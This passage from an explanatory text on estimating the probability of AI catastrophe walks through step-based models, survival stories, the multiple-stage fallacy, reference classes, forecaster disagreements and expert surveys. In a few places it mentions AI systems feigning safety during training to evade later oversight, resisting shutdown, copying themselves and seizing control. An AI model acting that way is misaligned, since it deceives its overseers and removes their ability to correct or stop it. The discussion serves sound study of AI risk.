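Unlike Carlsmith, who asked what has to go wrong, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne asked in *AI Survival Stories* what could go right. They look thousands of years ahead and count humanity as surviving if it avoids extinction, a drastic and very long-lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their own lives. Under this definition, humanity survives even if AI holds political power, as long as people keep a good deal of personal freedom.

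They describe four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI because the science is too hard. They object that AI could help to improve AI, and that millions of systems no smarter than people might still be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. The ban would have to cover the whole world and last for thousands of years, even though every country would be tempted to break it.

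The other two stories begin after someone has built extremely powerful AI. In the alignment story, humanity survives because the AI systems' goals give them no reason to destroy us. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this will happen by default, since AI systems may compete with humans for resources and humans will be trying to control them. In the oversight story, some systems do have goals that would lead them to destroy us, but people reliably detect these systems and switch them off. But oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, and there may be limits to how reliable people can make it.

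Humanity dies out or loses its autonomy only if all four stories fail. The chance of that is the product of each story's probability of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each probability is 70%, the chance of destruction is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The paper works through the calculation for several imaginary forecasters, and this table shows the chance of success each one gives to each story.

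| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to the chance of survival, where the optimist's 99.99% is only about three times the pessimist's 34%. For a forecaster who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance of success, the paper puts P(doom) between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

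Cappelen and colleagues think it is hard to justify a P(doom) below 5%. If you are 80% confident that one of the two plateaus will save us, that leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep P(doom) at 5% or less, you must then be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work in those cases. This shows what an optimist has to believe, but not that the belief is wrong. The case against the strong optimist depends on the difficulties with each story, and some of those difficulties are most serious over thousands of years. For example, a technical plateau that lasts until 2070 is much easier to believe in than one that lasts until the year 5000.

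The way a forecaster lays out the steps can also change the answer. Suppose a forecaster distrusts all specific stories about the future and gives each one a 20% chance. If she applies this habit to Carlsmith's six steps, she gets a P(doom) of 0.006%. If she applies it to the four survival stories, each has an 80% chance of failing, and she gets a P(doom) of 41%. Her scepticism lowers the first estimate because it applies to the steps towards catastrophe, and raises the second because it applies to the ways of avoiding one. Trying both layouts is an easy way to find out whether an estimate comes from beliefs about AI or from general scepticism.

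### When the steps depend on each other

The most common mistake is to estimate each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps: developers build an AI that seeks power, somebody deploys it, and nobody manages to stop it. Marta thinks the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. Each step has a 20% chance of happening in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one.

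In a careful world, the chance of all three steps happening is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. In a careless world, it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. Before she learns anything, her estimate should be the average of the two, which is 26%. If she instead multiplied the 50% chance she gives each step on its own, she would get 12.5%, less than half the correct figure.

The multiplication rule also gives 26% if Marta uses it properly. If developers build an AI that seeks power, she should conclude that she probably lives in the careless world, which raises her probability for the second step from 50% to 68%. If somebody then puts the AI to use, she can be nearly sure that the world is careless, and her probability for the third step rises to 76%. Multiplying 50%, 68% and 76% gives 26%. With six steps of this kind, the correct answer is 13%, while multiplying six separate 50% chances gives 1.6%.

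An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. A disaster that cost a trillion dollars might frighten governments into banning the most dangerous systems, which would make a total loss of human control less likely. The forecaster has to imagine in some detail a world where the earlier steps have happened, and ask what else would be true there. Carlsmith warns that this is hard to do well, so people may treat steps as less connected than they are.

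The blogger Scott Alexander ran into the problem with his own P(doom), which he discusses in *My AI Opinions*. He used to say 20%, when he didn't think a pause in AI development was realistic. He now sees about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful to stop. Multiplying 20% by the 60% chance of no pause would seem to give him a new estimate of 12%.

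He kept his 20%, partly because he thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer. If AI progresses slowly and causes some frightening accidents early on, governments are more likely to agree on a pause, but researchers are also more likely to solve alignment without one. Suppose half of possible worlds are fairly safe, with a 5% risk of doom, and the other half are dangerous, with a 35% risk, for an average of 20%. Now suppose a pause has a 60% chance of happening in the safe worlds and a 20% chance in the dangerous ones. Even if a pause removed the danger completely, the average risk would only fall to 15%, because most pauses would happen in the safe worlds.

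Alexander also thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger, perhaps by centuries, and a delay doesn't lower a P(doom) with no deadline. He admits he may simply have become attached to the number 20%.

Dependence matters for the survival stories too. An AI clever enough to fool people about its goals during training might also be good at avoiding detection afterwards, so failed alignment could make oversight less likely to work. A forecaster who thinks oversight works 40% of the time in general should use a lower number for cases where alignment has already failed.

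### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published an article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Trump won it. In *the multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the article as an example of a mistake he thinks people should avoid in general. The forecaster lists many stages an event has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them, which makes the event look almost impossible. For example, six stages at 50% each come to less than 2%.

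Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that 2% was a bad estimate, but Yudkowsky objects to the method. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes him as saying its main problem was dependence between the stages. When Silver thought about whether Trump could collect enough delegates in the spring, he was probably picturing the candidate he saw in August, when he should have pictured one who had already got through all the earlier stages and was therefore much stronger than Silver had believed.

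Even people who remember to do this are often reluctant to give any step a very high probability. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, returns to the nomination. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning it, which implies something like an 80% chance of getting enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the party convention if he did. Without the markets, 90% might have sounded overconfident. But a forecaster who refuses to use such high numbers can push the probability of anything towards zero by adding steps.

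The woman selling her flat could make the same mistake. She thinks there is an 80% chance that her buyer will go through with the purchase. For that to happen, the surveyor must find no serious problems, the bank must lend the buyer the money, his own buyer must not withdraw, and so on. If she lists ten such steps and gives each a cautious 90%, the chance of a sale falls to 35%. Her original 80% implies an average of nearly 98% per step, though that may sound reckless.

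Arbital warns that people who know some psychology may find these arguments especially persuasive because they have read about the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. Multiplying probabilities is a good way to correct that error. But someone who has learned to distrust detailed stories may not notice when a forecaster has split a simple story into unnecessary steps.

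One test is to repeat the estimate with fewer steps. Carlsmith did this by reducing his six to three:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%).
3. The dangerous ones disempower humanity to a catastrophic degree (20%).

The product is again about 5%. This is mildly reassuring, but he says it doesn't prove much, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had adjusted his numbers to be consistent. The test is more revealing for somebody who assigns 60% to nearly every step. She would get 5% with six steps and 22% with three, so her answer depends mostly on how many steps she wrote down.

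### Other routes to the same end

An estimate made by multiplying steps covers only the catastrophes that follow those steps. Carlsmith points out that somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and that AI systems lacking one of his three properties might also seek power. His product is therefore a lower bound, even for the kind of disaster he is considering. He also leaves out cases where AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Catastrophes that don't involve a takeover can make up more than half of the total probability, as they did in Christiano's 46%.

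Leaving out ways to survive, by contrast, raises the estimate. If each of the four survival stories has a 70% chance of failing, P(doom) is 24%. A fifth story with the same chance of failing would lower it to 17%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that there could be other survival stories but leave readers to calculate their effect.

Somebody who wants a high P(doom) can get one by listing many separate routes to catastrophe, just as somebody who wants a low one can list many steps that all have to happen. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a total of 41%. But the routes are rarely independent. A world that prevents one AI disaster is probably competent enough to prevent several others, which would make the true total lower.

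### Finding out where people disagree

Multiplying is still valid despite these errors, because the rule at the start of this section is always true and some events really do need many things to happen first. Carlsmith adds that guessing the final number directly can also go wrong, because it may obscure how many things have to happen. Someone who answers "20%" from intuition avoids the multiple-stage fallacy, but nobody can tell which other mistakes she has made.

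People usually quote Yoshua Bengio's P(doom) of about 20% without the reasoning behind it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes it in a list of estimates and notes that there is no standard method for calculating them. Two people could agree with Bengio's number for incompatible reasons. One might think there is a 50% chance that somebody builds human-level AI within the period and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do. The other might put those chances at 25% and 80%. They would discover their disagreement only once human-level AI was built, when the first person's estimate would rise to 40% and the second's to 80%.

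Splitting the estimate into steps reveals such differences in advance. Suppose a reader of Carlsmith's report is much more worried than he was in 2021 and gives his six steps 95%, 95%, 80%, 90%, 80% and 95%. Her total is 49%, nearly ten times his. She is more pessimistic about five of the six steps, but most of the gap comes from the difficulty of building safe systems and the chance that a very costly disaster grows into a total loss of control. Her numbers for those two steps are double his, which multiplies the total by four, while her other changes together multiply it by only 2.4. If they discussed their disagreement, they should focus on those two steps.

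The steps can also show that two people with the same P(doom), say 20%, want different things. Cappelen and colleagues discuss how someone who expects a worldwide ban to prevent catastrophe might react to a small AI accident. The accident could persuade governments to act, so preventing it might make a ban less likely. Someone who relies on oversight would want to prevent the accident and improve the methods for detecting the next one.

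These benefits don't require the final number to be accurate. Carlsmith warns readers to hold his probabilities "very lightly" and says he published them mainly to communicate his views and help people disagree productively.

### Why the range leans upwards

Most forecasters would rather give a range for each step than a single number. Suppose someone thinks each of six steps is between 60% and 90% likely, with 75% as her best guess. If every step is at 75%, the product is 18%. At 60% it is 5%, and at 90% it is 53%. Each step's range is symmetrical around 75%, but the product's range extends 13 percentage points below 18% and 35 above it.

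This happens because changing a step changes the result by the same proportion. Raising all six steps from 75% to 90% multiplies each by 1.2, which triples the result, while lowering them to 60% multiplies each by 0.8, which leaves about a quarter of it. But a result of 18% can fall by at most 18 points, while it can rise by up to 82.

The same is true of Carlsmith's own estimate. His central estimate was 5%, but using low values for every step gave about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Someone who hears only "5%" could easily imagine a much narrower range, such as 3% to 7%.

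The extremes apply only if he was wrong in the same direction about every step. That would be very unlikely if his errors were independent. When he drew each step's probability at random from its range, the overall range became somewhat narrower, but he thought this method missed some of the connections between the steps. Somebody who underestimates how hard AI is to control will probably be too optimistic about building a safe system, about catching a dangerous one before release, and about stopping it afterwards.

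Such shared errors affect the single best estimate as well as the range. Suppose the forecaster with six steps thinks it equally likely that all six have a probability of 60%, all 75% or all 90%. Her P(doom) should be the average of 5%, 18% and 53%, which is 25%. If she multiplied her six best guesses of 75% instead, she would report 18%.

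## Checking an estimate against precedents and other people's views

Many people arrive at a P(doom) by starting with a general sense of how likely disaster is, moving the number up or down as they think of considerations on each side, and perhaps adjusting it again after hearing what others think. Because they aren't multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, the multiple-stage fallacy is less of a danger, but their answer depends heavily on where they start and whom they listen to.

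### How Katja Grace reached 19%

In a 2023 conference talk, Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, explained her estimate to show the audience how to make their own. She focused on one scenario, in which AI systems with bad goals take control of the long-term future, whether or not they kill everyone.

Grace treated thinking as a resource, like petrol. Eight billion people do about eight billion years of thinking a year, divided fairly equally because each person has one brain. AI could produce far more thinking, for anybody's goals, so she asked what share of it would go towards bad futures. She used "agents" to mean AI systems that pursue goals, as opposed to tools such as a calculator or a map application.

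| Quantity | Grace's guess |
|---|---|
| Share of AI thinking that agents do | 28% |
| Share of their own thinking that agents can use for their own goals | 50% |
| Share of the tools' thinking that agents manage to control | 20% |
| Share of agents' goals that are bad | 50% |

Agents would direct 14% of all AI thinking through their own work and another 14% through the tools they control. Half of that 28%, or 14% of all AI thinking, would serve bad goals.

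She had reasons for these guesses, though she said she more or less made the numbers up. Companies will want agents because it is convenient to give a system a goal and let it work out how to reach it, but they may not want very ambitious ones. A couple who hire a wedding planner want help choosing the flowers and music, not someone to repair the family's quarrels to improve the seating plan. One reader objected that people keep such jobs narrow only because they expect the planner to be bad at everything else. If the planner were also brilliant at finances and family disputes, they might ask for help improving their lives in general.

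Grace found it harder to estimate the share of bad goals. Some people argue that so many goals are possible that an AI will almost certainly end up with a bad one. Grace replied that there are also countless ways to arrange metal, and people still make cars. AI can already draw a convincing human face without leaving out a feature, so perhaps it could learn human values better than anyone could write them down. But a system with quite different goals might only pretend to be safe during training, as Carlsmith also warned. Grace found the question unclear and estimated the share at half.

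An average of 14% doesn't show how often bad goals would get more of the thinking than good futures. Suppose bad goals get 5% of the thinking in eight out of ten possible worlds and 50% in the other two, which averages to 14%. If good futures get 20% in every world, bad goals get more than good futures in two worlds out of ten, but they would never get more if their share were 14% everywhere. Grace therefore built a model with a range for each quantity, and found that more thinking went to bad futures than to good ones in 27% of worlds.

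She then lowered this to about 18%, because AI systems with different bad goals would get in each other's way, and humans might still own most of the money and property even if AI did most of the thinking. Her overall figure that morning was 19%, but she told the audience not to take it very seriously because she might change it the next day.

Grace removed a third of the risk, reducing it from 27% to 18%, entirely by judgement. The effect of changing her earlier numbers is easier to check. Someone who accepts the objection about the wedding planner might raise the agents' share of AI thinking from 28% to 60%. The share going to bad goals would rise only from 14% to 19%, because Grace had already assumed that agents would control some of the tools. Raising the share of bad goals from 50% to 90% would matter more, taking the result to 26%.

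### Listing the ways things could go well

A participant in a discussion on LessWrong reached 20–30% more informally. They expected doom if people made only small efforts to prevent it, and then listed developments that might help:

- researchers might find a short description of something like "harmony and kindness" that works as a goal for AI
- enough of morality might be something that different kinds of minds would all arrive at
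- AI might help people to coordinate, perhaps by causing a frightening accident
- developers might use AI to do alignment research on a huge scale

They gave no probability to any of these, but thought that all four, together with the efforts they expected people to make, brought the risk down to 20–30%. If the four were independent and any one would be enough, each would need about a 29% chance for the risk to be 25%.

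The person they were talking to was more pessimistic, put the first three at 20%, 5% and 20%, and asked what the fourth meant. Even if any one of those three were enough on its own, the risk would still be 61%. The pessimist doubted that the first would be enough, because people could still plausibly ruin things in several ways.

The pessimist also described how the starting point affects people trying to be modest. Someone who expects things to go badly but can imagine a few unlikely ways for them to go well may settle on an 85% chance of doom, while someone who expects things to go well but can imagine a few unlikely disasters may settle on 15%. Their estimates differ by 70 percentage points even though both have allowed for being wrong.

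### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster can choose a starting point by finding a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency. If she has few cases, she can use Laplace's rule of succession. If an event happened in *s* out of *n* cases, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This keeps her from concluding that something is impossible just because it hasn't happened yet.

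The table applies the rule to four reference classes. The 3,000 centuries are roughly the age of our species, and the other counts are invented.

| Reference class | Count | Starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries of human existence | 0 out of 3,000 ended in extinction | 0.03% |
| Predictions that humanity was about to end | 0 out of 200 came true | 0.5% |
| Major new technologies | 0 out of 50 ended humanity | 2% |
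| Species that met a much more intelligent one | 10 out of 20 died out | 50% |

The highest figure is about 1,500 times the lowest, and each has a flaw. None of those 3,000 centuries contained an AI. We could only find failed predictions of human extinction, because nobody would have been left to record a correct one. Unlike AI, most technologies don't make plans. The species in the last row didn't design the ones that displaced them, whereas humans are designing AI. The count in that row also depends on which animals the forecaster includes, since many large mammals died out after humans arrived but rats did well.

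Forecasters can start from very different precedents. In 2023 a research group brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes each side's starting point. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans reached them. After eight weeks of discussion, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%.

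*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on the project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes some of the participants. One sceptic compared the warnings about AI to Y2K, the fear that computers everywhere would fail at the start of 2000. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct once humans arose. Another argued that nobody should start with an extremely confident estimate, because different reference classes suggest different starting points.

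A calculation supports that last argument. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the human centuries are the right comparison and a 10% chance that the displaced species are. Her starting estimate is then 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the comparison with the species. To start at 0.1%, she would have to give that comparison a weight of only about one in 750. She could still lower her estimate to 0.1% after looking at the details of AI, but the precedents alone wouldn't justify that figure unless she was almost certain that the human centuries were the right comparison.

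Precedents can also help with one part of the problem at a time. A participant in an earlier forecasting tournament said that he considered the meeting of humans and Neanderthals, but also the first governments that tried to train a standing army not to stage a coup. An army is stronger than the government that pays it, so its history says something about whether people can control what they have built, even if it says little about extinction. (Some people think no reference class is valid for AI at all.)

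### One's own reasoning and everyone else's

In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton put the risk above 50% based on his own reasoning, but at 10–20% after allowing for other people's opinions. The higher figure is his inside view, the estimate he reaches by thinking about how events would unfold. The lower figure is his all-things-considered estimate, which also accounts for the possibility that he is wrong and the fact that other informed people disagree with him.

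If two equally good doctors examine the same X-ray and only one sees a fracture, that doctor should become less sure. The same reasoning supports adjusting an estimate when others disagree with it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on what people should do when they disagree about whether to act, describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two perfectly rational people start with the same probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate and knows that the other is rational, their estimates must be equal. The paper adds that some scholars doubt how much this matters in practice, especially because people don't start with the same probabilities. The concerned and sceptical forecasters, for example, started with different ones.

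The theorem therefore gives no rule for how far Hinton should move. If his own figure was 50% and he thought other experts were at about 5%, an answer of 15% would mean giving his own reasoning a weight of 22%. That is a large concession for one of the people who know most about neural networks, but he may have thought that other people understood better how society would respond to them.

Someone choosing a career or voting on a law should normally use the all-things-considered estimate, because it includes more of the evidence, but someone collecting estimates from many people should ask for inside views. Grace advised her audience to make their own guess before combining it with anyone else's, partly because a community in which everyone defers can end up repeating one person's opinion. She also thought people work harder on a problem, and find more to do about it, when they understand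 for themselves why it is a problem.

### Counting the same opinion twice

A critic of P(doom) on LessWrong uses a jar of beans to explain the danger of adjusting an estimate toward someone else's. Averaging many people's guesses of how many beans the jar holds usually works well, because the high and low guesses tend to cancel out. But suppose the first person writes down 1,000. An expert who was about to write 5,000 sees that answer, decides she is probably too high, and writes 3,000.

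Doing this may have improved the expert's own answer. But the average of the two written answers is 2,000, while the average of what the two people separately thought is 3,000. The first guess now has three times as much influence on the average as the expert's judgement.

The same thing can happen to estimates of doom. Suppose five researchers have inside views of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which average 50%. All of them have read that experts put the risk at 10%, so each moves halfway towards that number. Their new answers are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. A journalist who averages these will report 30% as the view of five independent experts, although half the weight comes from the 10% they all read. Hinton's 10–20% would cause this problem in any average, because it already partly reflects other people's opinions.

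The critic offers his own inside view as an example of what to report. Whenever he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well without a mysterious breakthrough, he fails. In that sense his P(doom) is 100%, and he wants people to use that figure in averages, although his all-things-considered estimate is much lower. Averaging in his 100% seems a bad idea, because being unable to imagine a way out isn't strong enough evidence to justify that number. People in 1900 could not have described in detail how medicine would eradicate smallpox, but it did.

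The tournament participant who thought about Neanderthals and armies pointed out that his outside view, the part of his estimate that doesn't come from a detailed story about AI, consists largely of his own judgements about precedents. Reporting only his inside view would leave those judgements out. He could instead report everything except his adjustment for other people's estimates.

### Exchanging evidence instead of conclusions

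The critic prefers to ask people how their minds have changed. He imagines a man, gloomy by temperament, who starts out 99% sure that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, which is odds of 99 to 1. The man then learns about a promising alignment technique. It solves only part of the problem, but his odds fall to 9 to 1, or 90%.

The man's odds of disaster have fallen to one eleventh of what they were, so what he has learned is evidence of 11 to 1 in favour of a better outcome, even though anyone who hears "90%" will probably become more worried. The 11 to 1 is a likelihood ratio, which the previous section called a Bayes factor. Someone who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and found the technique equally impressive would move to odds of 1 to 11, or about 8%. The man's estimate is still high only because his temperament gave him a gloomy starting point, which nobody else needs to adopt.

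Likelihood ratios have problems too. If the listener has already read about the technique, she should not count it again. She may also disagree about how impressive it is, in which case she needs the details more than the number 11. And most people would struggle to say whether a piece of news was worth 3 to 1 or 11 to 1. Still, asking "What changed your mind, and by how much?" brings out the evidence that an estimate of 90% leaves out.

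### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Shapira recalls that a debate on his podcast between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball became much clearer to him once they gave their P(doom)s. Tegmark's was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%. The numbers showed how far apart they were, but not why. Three studies have looked for the reasons behind such differences.

One possible reason is that sceptics don't know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI, then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

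The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

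Only 21% of respondents said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means that AI systems with very different goals would have some aims in common, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research.

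The evidence for this is fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about AI safety. The passages, which ranged from a warning by a leading AI researcher to an ordinary news article, had no clear effect on respondents' views, though a few minutes' reading might not change much. About nine in ten of the people who received the survey didn't answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

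### Eight weeks of argument

The project with the two groups of forecasters, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why, tested the same explanation much more thoroughly. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The other group was 11 AI safety researchers and other knowledgeable people whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The size of the gap between the groups therefore results from how the organisers chose them, and is not evidence about experts in general. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the participants in the second group.

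The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, debated online and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that fall had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously that spring.

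Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how scholars in other fields answered when asked whether their collaboration had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% said there was none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. The concerned group's summary included the first point on the sceptics' own list, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. But the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This omission may have been important because, as the previous section showed, a cautious forecaster's answer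 can depend on which of these two lists she works from.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

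Part of the reason is mathematical. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by their likelihood. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a higher chance would by itself push her average above 0.1%. The groups also wanted different evidence, with sceptics caring most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, and the concerned participants caring most about progress in alignment.

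Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of AI causing extinction, halving the population or making people's lives very bad, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about the risk by 2100 was therefore about how quickly AI would have these effects.

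The groups also differed over how far to trust a long theoretical argument. One reader of the summary suggested that this was only a result of their positions, because someone who expects the future to be like the past can just point to the past, while someone who expects a break with it has to explain how. Another reader agreed but didn't think this helped the concerned group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them, and this one had failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. That is a good reason for the concerned group to lower their estimates somewhat. The reason would be stronger if the superforecasters' records covered events like this, but most of the evidence on forecasting comes from political questions that resolve within two years.

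### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, and extract the chain of reasons behind each conclusion about AI's risks and effects. Two models worked separately on every task, a third combined their results, and human coders checked the chains of thirty speakers. They released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

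Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 were about existential risk. The models compared the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain if the speakers settled all the others. If the speakers disagreed equally about everything they mentioned, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
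|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

So optimists and pessimists mostly accept the same current facts and disagree about what AI will do and how. The low figure for values makes sense, because whether extinction would be terrible doesn't affect whether it will happen. Values matter more when people decide which outcomes count as doom, or how much risk to accept.

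These people were all guests on one podcast, and some spoke years before today's AI systems existed. People also leave many of their values unstated, and the premises the models filled in are only guesses at what a speaker had in mind. Still, the main division that Koçak and colleagues found resembles the one in Field's survey. Pessimists thought that AI could develop goals and abilities nobody intended, and optimists thought that people would design it without any drive to harm humans.

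For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are at opposite ends of the table of public estimates, though both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that everyone will have an AI assistant to block manipulation by other AIs, the way a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and compares controlling them forever to keeping the most complex program ever written free of bugs for a hundred years. LeCun also appeals to precedent, arguing that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy accepts that we can recover from cybersecurity mistakes, but says that an existential catastrophe would give us no second chance.

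## Asking many people in surveys and forecasting panels

Podcast guests and recruited forecasters can show how people argue about AI, but finding out how common each view is requires asking a large group the same question. AI Impacts, the research organisation where Katja Grace works, did this with AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The latest results, published in September 2026, are based on answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

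AI Impacts asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3%, and the median was 10%. Across this question and two other versions of it, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

Newspapers often report this as the chance that AI kills everyone, although the question also covers disempowerment and sets no time limit. The survey probably underrepresents the people who build the most advanced systems, because the leading companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its addresses.

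### A median that doubled

Grace, Stewart and colleagues had asked the same question in the autumn of 2023 and got a median of 5%, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median therefore doubled in little more than a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubling doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried. In 2022 the mean was 15.7%, though only 149 people answered the question that year.

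The median moved so much more than the mean because people tend to give round numbers. Many answer 5% or 10%, and few answer 7%. If 48% of researchers answer at least 10% in one year and 51% do in the next, the median doubles from 5% to 10%, although only three researchers in a hundred have changed their answers.

Some of the rise may be due to changes in who responded rather than changes of opinion, because each round had different respondents and the response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The safest reading is that researchers' average estimate has risen by two or three percentage points since 2022.

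### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version was about extinction caused by future AI advances. Another limited this to the next 100 years. The third was about extinction caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems.

The 100-year version got a slightly lower mean than the general one, 14.4% against 16.2%, which makes sense because it covers a shorter period. The version about losing control got a higher mean, 19.4%, and a median of 10%, against 5% for the general version. This order can't be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could ruin us and can't be more likely than all the ways together. With 1,321 people answering the general version and 661 the version about control, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this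 large, and the same gap had appeared in 2022.

One explanation is the conjunction fallacy, since only this version describes how the disaster would happen. Another is that some respondents misread the question and estimated how bad things would be if humans lost control. Either way, a few words changed the mean by about three percentage points.

Nearly all respondents also answered an indirect question. They were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among several kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). The mean probability for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, and the median was 5%.

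The mean for this question was little more than half that of the general version. It should have been higher than the others, since the question assumes that very powerful AI arrives and doesn't limit the bad outcomes to extinction and disempowerment. Perhaps people were less willing to give the worst outcome 60% or 80% when they had to leave room for the good and middling ones. If so, the direct questions may produce means that are too high, because they let respondents think about disaster without considering other outcomes.

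The medians are more stable than the means. The median answer to each of the four questions was 5% or 10% in 2023, and AI Impacts emphasizes this consistency. But all four might share a problem, because many people who have no practice with small probabilities say "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events gave far lower answers. A factor of a million is the difference between 5% and about 1 in 20 million.

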